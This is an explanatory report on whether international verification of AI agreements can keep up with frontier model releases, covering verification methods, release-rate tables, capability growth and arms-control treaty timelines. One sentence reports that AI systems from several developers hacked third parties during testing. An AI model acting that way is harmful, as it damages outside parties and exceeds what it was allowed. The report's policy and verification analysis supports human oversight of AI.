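# Can international verification keep pace with AI model releases?

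## What international verification is and what keeping pace means

International verification is how states check whether other states are keeping an agreement. States have had decades to refine it in nuclear arms control, but it is new to artificial intelligence (AI). In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) date intense policy attention to the most capable AI systems only to 2023 and describe the methods for checking them as nascent. AI companies release major models every few weeks to months, while treaties and inspection systems have usually taken years. Whether states could check one another's AI promises fast enough to matter is an open question, partly because "fast enough" is hard to define.

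Diplomats have only begun to approach the problem. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Under such a system, each government reports on itself and cannot inspect the other. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), argued that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system. If the two governments ever agree on those requirements, each will want to know whether the other's developers are meeting them.

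### One agreement between two states

Suppose that two states, A and B, agree that no model above a stated level of risk will go on release untested. A company in A then finishes a new model, and A's government tells B that the model has passed. For B to believe this, all of the following have to be true:

1. The model that A declared is the one the company trained and the one it will release.
2. That model went through the agreed tests, with the results that A reported.
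3. A's known data centres did not also train or run some other model that A left out.
4. A has no hidden data centre where it could do the same thing.

The list adapts a framework from Baker and colleagues, who separate declared uses of AI chips from undeclared ones. They also point out that a state wanting to cheat will pick whichever item is easiest to fake, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance at the weakest item. If B would spot a false test result nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only one time in ten (invented figures), B's chance of catching a careful cheat is one in ten.

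A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether it gives a novice useful help towards a biological weapon. *Compute* means both the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the amount of calculation those chips do. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) counts any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance as verification. *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) adds that the check should ideally succeed while both sides keep their most important secrets, which is much of what makes verification difficult.

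### Why a rival state is harder to check than a company

Governments already check AI companies at home. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment first published, details this arrangement. Whether or not it works well, the state has authority over the companies, so it can demand documents and its courts can punish companies that lie.

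Nobody stands above A and B in that way. The party with something to prove (the *Prover*, a term borrowed from computer security) may be a government with its own intelligence service and the power to silence whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues therefore ask for methods that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation, which is much harder than catching a careless firm. A Prover can also refuse to cooperate. Nuclear non-proliferation partly addresses this by presuming that a refusal indicates a violation, but somebody still has to act on that presumption.

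The checking party, or *Verifier*, also poses a problem, because an inspector with enough access to confirm compliance can often steal secrets. War on the Rocks, a security policy publication, relays a comparison by Vaynman and Volpe between missiles in fixed silos and biological weapons. A silo is large, immobile and easy to recognise. A fermenter may be producing beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the plant around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Data centres are more like fermenters, because the same building can be used to train a forbidden model one month and answer customers' questions the next, with no difference visible in a satellite photograph of the roof. Harack and colleagues therefore give *unilateral* techniques, such as satellite imagery and espionage, a supporting role. These techniques reveal the broad shape of a rival's activity and make false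 declarations riskier. Checking the details of a computation requires *cooperative* verification, in which the Prover takes part.

States might put up with all this because, without it, each risks holding back alone. Each would rather that both hold back than that neither does, but a state that holds back alone does worst, because it weakens its own industry and still faces the hazards of its rival's systems. Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. According to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026), if nobody can check an agreement, each signatory has reason to assume the worst of the others and to cheat in turn.

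### From a goal to a claim

Nobody can check the goal of "no dangerous models" as it stands. The first obstacle is the word "dangerous". Yuyuan Tantian's *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026) ("Picking the low-hanging fruit of US-China AI cooperation"), from a Chinese state media commentary account, reports that the two countries classify AI risks differently and so mean different things by a "major risk". It says Americans worry about catastrophe for human society, while the Chinese side worries about concrete risks that arise in actual use. Chinese also has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", which can cause confusion. A and B could therefore sign a text about a "stated level of risk" in good faith and still disagree about whether the first model they considered exceeded it.

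So the two states have to replace the word with something they can measure. They might turn the goal into a rule that, before wide release, a developer must test any frontier model for how much it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, fix whatever the test finds, and test again. For a particular model, the rule then becomes a claim that is either true or false, such as "this model took more than X operations to train, it went through test suite Z before release, and it scored below Y". Baker and colleagues find that checking quite different rules, from limits on military models to duties of disclosure, mostly involves the same job of identifying which models, data and code a developer really used and then running the desired tests on them.

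Training compute is easier to verify than a test score, but it is a looser proxy for danger. A cap on compute, the Lowy Institute's example of a checkable rule, refers to a physical quantity that a Verifier can estimate without querying the model. To establish a test score, B must trust the test, the conditions under which it was run, and the identity of the model that took it. Verifying either measure still doesn't establish that a model is safe. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that showing a model scored below Y does not show that models scoring below Y are safe, and that settling this takes a separate analysis, which inspection cannot supply.

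### Three approaches to checking

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) start from claims of this kind in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum, the organisation behind the International Dialogues on AI Safety, released on 24 November 2026. They discuss three complementary approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity. These labels correspond roughly to divisions in earlier work, which is a good source of examples.

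Oversight broadly means using people to check developers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists human audits and whistleblower protections among its methods, and Baker and colleagues add staff interviews. These methods have precedents and need no new technology. Their weakness is that they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

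Proof means evidence that an outsider can test without trusting whoever supplies it. One building block is the *cryptographic commitment*. A company feeds its model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model) into a function that returns a short string. The string does not disclose the weights, but a different set of weights will not match it. If the company gives B the string on the day of the evaluation, B can later check whether a model presented as the released one is the model the evaluators tested. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptographic tools like this already let a developer convince outsiders that an event took place without exposing the model's weights or data. That is correct, but the string only identifies a file. B also wants to know which file the company's servers are running, and for that it has to trust a machine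 at some point.

*Confidential computing*, a security feature of some recent chips, is meant to provide that trust. Two parties agree on a piece of code, each feeds in private material (a model from one side, test questions from the other), and each learns only the result. OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, has piloted the approach with the company Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI testing body. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published the view that such checks could run at scale today. That may be true between a company and a friendly institute, but A and B are states, and the UN board doubts that the feature's confidentiality would hold against every attack a state could mount.

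Infrastructure means chips, data centres and the electricity that powers them. Its appeal is that people can copy code and data at no cost but cannot copy a chip, so a Verifier can count chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) lists three things a Verifier would want to know: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AIs can do. Counting chips helps with the first and monitoring them helps with the second, but the third still requires an evaluation.

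The case of A and B shows why Shih and colleagues call the approaches complementary. B would learn nothing about an undeclared model from even a flawless proof about the declared one. A full account of A's chips might expose the undeclared model without showing B whether the declared one passed its tests. One of A's engineers might know about both models but stay silent out of loyalty.

### Three kinds of time

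People who doubt that verification can keep up usually compare the years a treaty takes with the months between model releases, which mixes up three different quantities.

*Set-up time* is the time it takes to build a verification system before its first check. Estimates for AI are long and vary. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Schemes that rely on personnel come together comparatively quickly, and add-on devices outside the chip might take as little as several months, but new features inside the chip would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's hardware. The experts the UN board consulted gave an even wider range of estimates for hardware-based checks between states, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

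*Cycle time* is how long one check takes, from request to result. *Revision time* is how long it takes to change a rule, threshold or test once it is out of date.

A system can be slow to build but quick to use. One example is the network of stations that detects nuclear explosions. The UN General Assembly adopted the test-ban treaty behind it in 1996, and the stations took years to build; Australia alone now hosts 21 of the facilities. But the seismic waves from an underground explosion reach the nearest instruments within minutes. The network's speed is better judged by how quickly it detects an explosion than by how long it took to build.

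Suppose A and B take five years to build their system, each check then takes ten days, and a company releases a model every two months. Once the system is running, it keeps up easily. If they instead set it up in three months but each check takes a year, it falls behind at the first release. Comparing the years a treaty takes with the months between model releases is therefore not enough by itself to determine whether verification can keep pace.

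Set-up time does determine how many models are released before the first check, which is thirty in the five-year case. How much this gap matters depends on whether cruder methods can fill it. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, considers this for the most ambitious kind of agreement, a treaty to pause training. Because the technical tools are not ready, it says, such a treaty today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. On this view, states can have early verification, but they lose the use of the chips until better tools let the data centres turn back on.

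### The test for keeping pace

Verification keeps pace if its result arrives before the harm that the rule exists to prevent, and if the rule still fits the models it covers.

The deadline in the first question is the moment harm occurs, and the release date is only sometimes a good approximation of it. If a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot take them back, so a verification result that comes a day later is of very little use. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it can withdraw it, and a result two weeks after release may still prevent most of the damage. Harm can also occur before release. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, recalls disclosures from that summer that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties during testing. A check that B schedules for the week before release would have come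 too late to prevent those hacks, however fast it ran, and the agreement between A and B would not have covered them because it applies only to release.

That is already a failure of fit, the subject of the second question, and rules also fit less well as they age. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute, so a threshold of X operations that caught every worrying model in one year may miss some of them two years later. B could then verify the threshold perfectly and on time without learning anything useful. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued its first AI safety framework in 2024, a second in 2025, and then *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), whose preface describes AI moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Each revision took about a year, and China didn't need a rival's agreement to make it.

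GovAI describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early risks entrenching ineffective policy and waiting leaves society exposed. Drafters can avoid part of this dilemma by choosing definitions that adjust as technology changes. Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" computing as what thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. They avoid tying the definition to today's leading chips because today's industrial hardware may later become consumer hardware. A threshold defined this way rises as chips improve, without new negotiation. Nobody has an equally simple method for updating the test suite, which people must rewrite whenever models learn to do something the old questions didn't cover.

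## How fast frontier models are released and improved

Whether a verification result arrives in time depends on how often new models are released and how much more capable they become during verification. The release rate for 2026 ranges from one new model every six days to one every three months, depending on what counts as a new model.

### Flagship releases in 2026

A company's *flagship* is its most capable model, or the most capable in one product line. Anthropic has had two such lines since June, Opus and the stronger Fable. The release dates for both lines come from Anthropic's *Release notes* and, for the newest model, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). The dates for OpenAI's recent models come from *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) and *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2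 Sol* (Willison, 2026). Kimi K3's date comes from *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), and the rest come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba are Chinese developers.

| Developer and line | Releases in 2026 | Days between releases | Average gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus | 4.6 (5 Feb), 4.7 (16 Apr), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 Jul), 5.5 (22 Sep) | 70, 42, 57, 60 | 57 |
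| Anthropic, Claude Fable | 5 (9 Jun), 5.1 (1 Sep), 5.2 (9 Nov) | 84, 69 | 77 |
| OpenAI, GPT | 5.4 (5 Mar), 5.5 (23 Apr), 5.6 Sol (26 Jun), 6 Astra (3 Sep), 6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | 49, 64, 69, 75 | 64 |
| Google, Gemini | 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), 3.5 Flash (19 May) | 89 | 89 |
| Moonshot, Kimi | K2.5 (27 Jan), K2.6 (20 Apr), K3 (16 Jul) | 83, 87 | 85 |
| Z.ai, GLM | 5 (11 Feb), 5.1 (7 Apr) | 55 | 55 |
| Alibaba, Qwen | 3.5 Plus (16 Feb), 3.6 Plus (31 Mar), 3.6 Max Preview (20 Apr) | 43, 20 | 32 |

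For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the table uses the date of their initial release to a limited group of users. It includes Gemini 3.5 Flash, nominally a lighter model, because Epoch gives it almost the same score as Gemini 3.1 Pro. It omits Gemini 4 because it has no confirmed launch date, and its coverage of Chinese models is thin after April.

Most individual model lines therefore get a new model every two to three months, but releases are more frequent when lines are combined. Anthropic released an Opus or Fable model every 40 days on average, or a model every 25 days if its cheaper Sonnet and Haiku lines are included. Between 27 January and 23 April, the period the table covers most fully, six developers released twelve models, about one every eight days. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 counted more companies in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) ("A new flagship every six days on average").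 It found 14 flagships from OpenAI and Anthropic between the start of the year and 22 September, one every 19 days, and at least 28 more from ten Chinese companies. The combined rate was roughly one every six days.

Both kinds of count are correct. A Verifier needs the gap within one line to estimate how long a result stays current, and the pooled gap to estimate how many checks it has to run at once. Suppose that state B takes 30 days to check each new model. If it checks only the Opus line, it finishes about four weeks before the next model comes out. If it checks every flagship in the world, at one every six days, it has five checks running at any moment and needs enough evaluators to staff them.

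A verification result can become outdated even before two newer models have been released, because customers switch models. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reported data from the web hosting company Vercel that put the half-life of a model in use at six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. Vercel's customers are mostly software developers, who probably switch faster than hospitals or ministries do. For such developers, a check that finishes six weeks after release covers a model many have already stopped using. Companies also retire models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and, as 新智元 reported, scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for 14 October.

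### Which companies are speeding up

Segreto collected 67 flagship models that seven developers have released since March 2023. The average gap between releases across the group fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Segreto says much of this fall comes from more companies releasing models. If eight companies each release a model every two months, the industry releases about one a week, even if none of them has sped up.

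Some developers did speed up. By Segreto's count, Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same periods. Google's gap widened in 2026. The accuracy of these averages depends on which models are counted. Segreto describes Meta as having released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Epoch's list includes Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, which scored close to the best models of the time.

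The figure also depends on which models count as flagships. Anthropic's release dates give exactly Segreto's 29 days if the mid-priced Sonnet models are included, and 41 days if they are not.

The evidence for further acceleration within 2026 is weak. 新智元 calculated on 22 September that Anthropic's gap between flagship releases had fallen from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second, but the next flagship, Fable 5.2, took another 48 days. The gaps in the Opus line show no trend. OpenAI's flagship gaps have lengthened every time, from 49 days to 75, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said in September that the company had fallen behind its rivals' pace. At least part of the delay was deliberate. Axios reported that OpenAI held Astra back to add safety testing after concluding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level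 in the company's safety policy. OpenAI also kept releasing cheaper models, including GPT-6 Sol and Luna 19 days after Astra, so a count of every named model would show no slowdown.

Forecasts of future release rates differ a good deal. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicted in September that there would be a new model every day by early 2027. Segreto extrapolates that this will happen around 2030 for the industry as a whole, 2031 for Anthropic alone and 2033 for OpenAI, but doubts even those dates. Part of the past speed-up came from companies learning to release small upgrades instead of saving everything for one annual launch, a change they can make only once. Releases in the second half of 2026 fit the slower forecast better. Someone drafting an agreement today could reasonably plan for a significant model every month or two from each leading company.

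### Release counts and capability

Counting releases treats minor and major upgrades alike. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, helps distinguish them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3, and Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 ten weeks later. Their uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, so on this measure B would have lost very little by skipping the second model. GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 169.

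Epoch reported the latter figure in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, along with a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the spring and autumn scores are on the same scale, it rose 15 points in 200 days, from GPT-5.5 Pro's 159 in April to Fable 5.2's 174 in November, which is nearly twice that rate. So capability was rising faster while OpenAI was releasing flagships less often, and a Verifier who tracked only release dates would have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down.

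Scores on individual tests can rise much more abruptly than a composite index. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles meant to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems, came out in March 2026, when the leading model scored 0.37% and humans scored 100%. 新智元 reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version, and 99.9% when run inside a particular software framework. If a treaty had adopted this test in March with a threshold somewhere in the middle, a model would have crossed it about six months later. The margin would have depended on the software around the model.

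People most often extrapolate from a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

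### What a delay costs at that rate

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. If the time horizon of frontier models doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow by about a fifth during a 30-day review (2^(0.27), or 1.21). Over a two-year negotiation, it would double 6.7 times, growing by a factor of about 100.

The result for the long delay depends heavily on the doubling time, *d*. An increase from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, though the comparison is rough because METR's tasks changed during that period. Segreto, writing in the summer, used the older figure of about seven months.

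| Length of delay | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | 4.2 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| 30 days | 21% | 18% | 10% |
| 1 year | 10 times | 7 times | 3 times |
| 2 years | 102 times | 53 times | 11 times |

For a check that takes ten or thirty days, it hardly matters which of the table's three estimates is right. The model under review will be somewhat behind the frontier when the result comes in, but still recognisably of the same generation. Over a two-year negotiation, the estimates differ by a factor of nine, and even the slowest implies that frontier capabilities would change greatly before the talks ended. This is a reason to put little specific about capabilities into a text that takes years to agree.

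The hundredfold figure is not a forecast. A hundred times 27 hours is 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work, and METR already finds current models hard to measure.

Forecasts of AI progress also depend on the kind of curve they extend, which matters little over a month but enormously over two years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures of capability. It then tested how well each curve predicted results not used in the fitting. The Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and a steeper one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. On that reading, progress became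 two to three times faster in a single jump and then held steady. But several curves that keep getting steeper fitted individual measures about as well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a growth rate.

The fourth measure, built from unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that did accelerate draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark answers automatically, so developers can use the results to train models. Capabilities that matter to a treaty may not accelerate in the same way. Help with finding software flaws probably will, since an exploit either works or doesn't, but practical help in a biology laboratory is slower and more expensive to score. A model whose time horizon on software tasks doubles certainly doesn't become twice as dangerous.

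When companies release models more often, a chart with one point per release can show faster progress even if the underlying technology is advancing no faster. To check for this effect, Epoch also repeated its analysis with capability measured by day instead of by release, and the main findings held.

The pace of improvement will depend partly on how much AI speeds up its own development. 新智元 reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026, 12% in May and 26% in August. If that share keeps rising, the doubling time could shorten further. But Segreto expects supplies of power, chips and capital to slow progress eventually, because they grow far more slowly than the AI systems that depend on them.

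### Why public release is a poor trigger for checks

Under the agreement between A and B, a model has to pass its tests before its release date, but recent models have had more than one such date. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June, and LLM Reference's *GPT-5.6 Models by OpenAI* dates its general availability to 9 July. A ten-day check that began on 26 June would have ended three days before general availability, but ten days after the partners got access.

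Anthropic's Mythos models had a much longer interval between limited preview and general release. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, a strictly limited group had access to a preview from early April, and Fable 5, the version for general use, followed only on 9 June. On 28 May, Anthropic publicly released Opus 4.8, which still lagged Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026). Under a rule that applied only to general release, B's evaluators would have been testing Opus 4.8 while selected customers were using a stronger model.

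Companies also use models before releasing them. During prerelease testing of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's engineers used it to finish software migrations that they describe as otherwise infeasible, and the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. This makes little difference to a treaty concerned with what the public can do with a model. But if a treaty is meant to control how AI speeds up AI research, a check at release would come after much of that effect, because a company can have a model working on its successor weeks before the model is released.

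The version of a model that an outside evaluator tests may differ from the one released. *Post-training* is further training that changes an existing model's abilities or behaviour, often with less compute than the original training, and it can continue almost until launch. Some early users of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in loops and abandoned tasks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explaining that the company made substantial changes in the final three to four days, which some reviewers had probably missed. An outside evaluator who had started a week before launch could have missed them too, and would then have certified a version that OpenAI did not release.

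Companies keep changing models after launch, often without renaming them. On 28 May, OpenAI updated the style and quality of GPT-5.5 Instant's answers, according to release notes that the user tech234a1 shared on a technology forum in *GPT-5.5 Instant Update* (2026). *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that the company updated GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August, but only inside ChatGPT. Developers using the model through OpenAI's programming interface still got the earlier behaviour, so one name covered two versions. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that scores for models already released may differ slightly from those it published before, because it keeps changing the models.

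Most of these updates concerned tone and accuracy and probably had no bearing on whether a model could help build a weapon, but B still has to verify that. From a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from a model's weights, B could tell that the weights had changed, but not whether the change was trivial or dangerous. B could also miss differences in safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If those safeguards are separate from the weights, both products yield the same string, even though Mythos will help with requests that Fable blocks. A and B would therefore need a rule for which changes to the model or its safeguards require a fresh check.

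### Models that nobody can recall

A company can quickly withdraw a model that it hosts itself. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after launch, and restored it on 1 July. If B's evaluators had reported a serious problem during the first week, Anthropic could have cut off access.

The developer of an *open-weight* model, one whose weights have been published, cannot shut it off, because deleting the original file does not affect downloaded copies. The owners of those copies can also train them further, including to remove safeguards, and can decline any later patch from the developer.

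Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch's *Data Insights* reported in October that the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Both open and closed models come from China and the United States. Moonshot and Z.ai have published weights for several of their leading models, but Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. OpenAI and Google have each published weights for some smaller models.

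This lag gives states a rough deadline. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI restricted the most powerful of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. If the lag of six to seven months holds, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear around March or April 2027, and nobody could restrict it afterwards. The lag is an average, and a developer might publish sooner or not at all.

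The harm may also be smaller than the capability suggests. Polls that Epoch ran with Ipsos in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents since Fable 5's launch. But Fable 5 is a hosted model with safeguards, so the polls are weak evidence about what would happen if a developer published the weights of a comparable model. On the dates above, if a 30-day check of Astra had begun at its launch, the two governments would have had about five months after the check to agree on what to do before its open-weight equivalent arrived.

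## Negotiating an agreement and changing it later

If A and B spend two years negotiating, the text they agree on could already be out of date for the models it covers. Past arms control treaties give some idea of whether two years is realistic. They also show several ways to update a treaty without renegotiating it. An AI agreement would need such updates far more often than a missile treaty did.

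### How long five agreements took

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon, and the Comprehensive Test Ban would prohibit all nuclear explosions.

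| Treaty | Talks began | Signature | Entry into force | First on-site inspection | First talks to first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | May 1955 | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | No inspections in the treaty | – |
| INF | Nov 1981 | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 Jun 1988 | 1 Jul 1988 | 6 years 7 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | Jun 1997 | About 17 years |
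| Comprehensive Test Ban | Jan 1994 | 24 Sep 1996 | Not in force | None yet | Nearly 33 years so far |
| New START | 24 Apr 2009 | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | 13 Apr 2011 | 2 years |

The Partial Test Ban dates come from the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Most of the INF dates come from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which dates the start of American inspections to 1 July 1988. The U.S. Department of Defense gives the New START dates up to entry into force, and the U.S. State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011) records the arrival of the first American team in Russia.

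How long a treaty took to negotiate depends on the starting date chosen. A UN subcommittee first took up a test ban in May 1955, but the treaty was signed three weeks after the final round of talks opened on 15 July 1963. The INF negotiations took six years, or less than three if the count starts when talks resumed in March 1985 after a Soviet walkout.

### Whether inspections slow a treaty down

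Negotiators in Moscow settled the Partial Test Ban in ten days, but it is the only treaty in the table without inspections. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* describes how disputes over inspections had repeatedly stalled earlier talks. In the summer of 1958 an international group of experts took two months to conclude that monitoring stations, backed by inspections where needed, could verify a full ban. Talks opened that autumn and soon stalled over the inspections. By early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept two or three a year, but the United States wanted more. In July the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, ruled out even one, arguing that it would help Western spies. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

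Leaving out inspections was not enough by itself. In September 1961, President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests without inspections, but Moscow, which had just resumed testing, refused. The Cuban missile crisis and growing public anger about fallout came between that refusal and the treaty. Years of discussion had also removed much of the disagreement, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. So the ten days depended on dropping inspections, on eight years of preparation, and probably on the fear caused by the missile crisis.

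The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was negotiated quickly, but it did not cover underground tests. Kennedy won over his military chiefs by promising an extensive programme of them, and they continued for three more decades. An AI agreement limited in the same way would cover what other countries can see from outside, such as the publication of a model's weights, but not what companies do with models internally.

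New START shows that a treaty with inspections can be negotiated quickly. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and the negotiators finished in just under twelve months. But they were replacing START I, which had taken nine years to negotiate and under which inspectors had already visited both sides' bases hundreds of times. The two governments already had working definitions, trained inspectors and a channel for notifications. They still missed their deadline, which was START I's expiry in December 2009. DVIDS's *New START Treaty to Take Effect Feb. 5*, from the US military's news service, notes that neither country hosted an inspection after the expiry. The gap lasted 16 months. Nuclear arsenals change slowly enough for that to be tolerable, but a company releasing a model every two months would have released eight in that time.

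INF is the better comparison for AI, because its negotiators had no such predecessor. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* describes it as the first treaty in which the superpowers used extensive on-site inspections. Most of the six years went on the politics of getting both governments to want inspections, and there were no negotiations at all in 1984. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in principle at Reykjavik in October 1986. Writing the inspection rules took months. The United States put forward a draft text in March 1987, and the two leaders signed a treaty nine months later, with what FAS calls the most detailed verification system in nuclear arms control up to then.

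The first INF inspection took place just under 21 months after the Reykjavik summit, and the first New START inspection took place 24 months after formal talks began. These cases suggest that about two years is a reasonable planning figure for A and B, counted from when both leaders have accepted inspections in principle. That may be optimistic, because INF inspectors were looking for missiles and launchers, which both sides already knew how to recognise.

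### The wait after signature

States can also lose years between signing a treaty and bringing it into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty must be ratified by 44 named countries before it takes effect. Eight of them have never ratified it and Russia has withdrawn its ratification, so thirty years after signature the treaty is not in force and no state can request an on-site inspection under it. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states and reached that number in under four years. The INF Treaty and New START each needed only two ratifications, which took six months and ten months respectively.

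The nearest precedent for a compute threshold is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons. It took 16 years to enter into force, largely because the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. Both governments declared in 1976 that they would respect the limit in the meantime, and they eventually negotiated a new verification protocol.

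A and B could likewise begin before ratification. International law lets states apply a treaty provisionally if they agree to, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty's monitoring stations have operated for decades under a preparatory commission. Governments can also hire early. The United States set up its inspection agency for the INF Treaty five weeks after signing it, more than four months before it entered into force. Starting early doesn't speed up the diplomacy, but it avoids adding set-up time at the end.

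### Changing a treaty without renegotiating it

The ordinary process for amending a treaty is slow by design. Under the Partial Test Ban Treaty, a majority of all the parties, including the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, must approve an amendment and then ratify it. States have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970. If A and B wrote a compute threshold into the main text of a treaty like these, they probably could not change it later.

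Treaty drafters have found several ways around the problem. The times below are the shortest that each set of rules normally permits.

| Route and example | Steps | Shortest time | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework with later protocols (Vienna Convention on the ozone layer) | Circulate a draft protocol, adopt it at a meeting, wait for ratifications | 6 months, plus ratification | Any state can stay out |
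| Technical annex (Chemical Weapons Convention) | Executive council reviews and recommends; silence counts as approval; change takes effect | 9 months, plus up to 3 for the review | One objection sends it to the full conference |
| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol) | Circulate a proposal, adopt it at a meeting, notify all parties | 12 months | Enough states to prevent a two-thirds vote |
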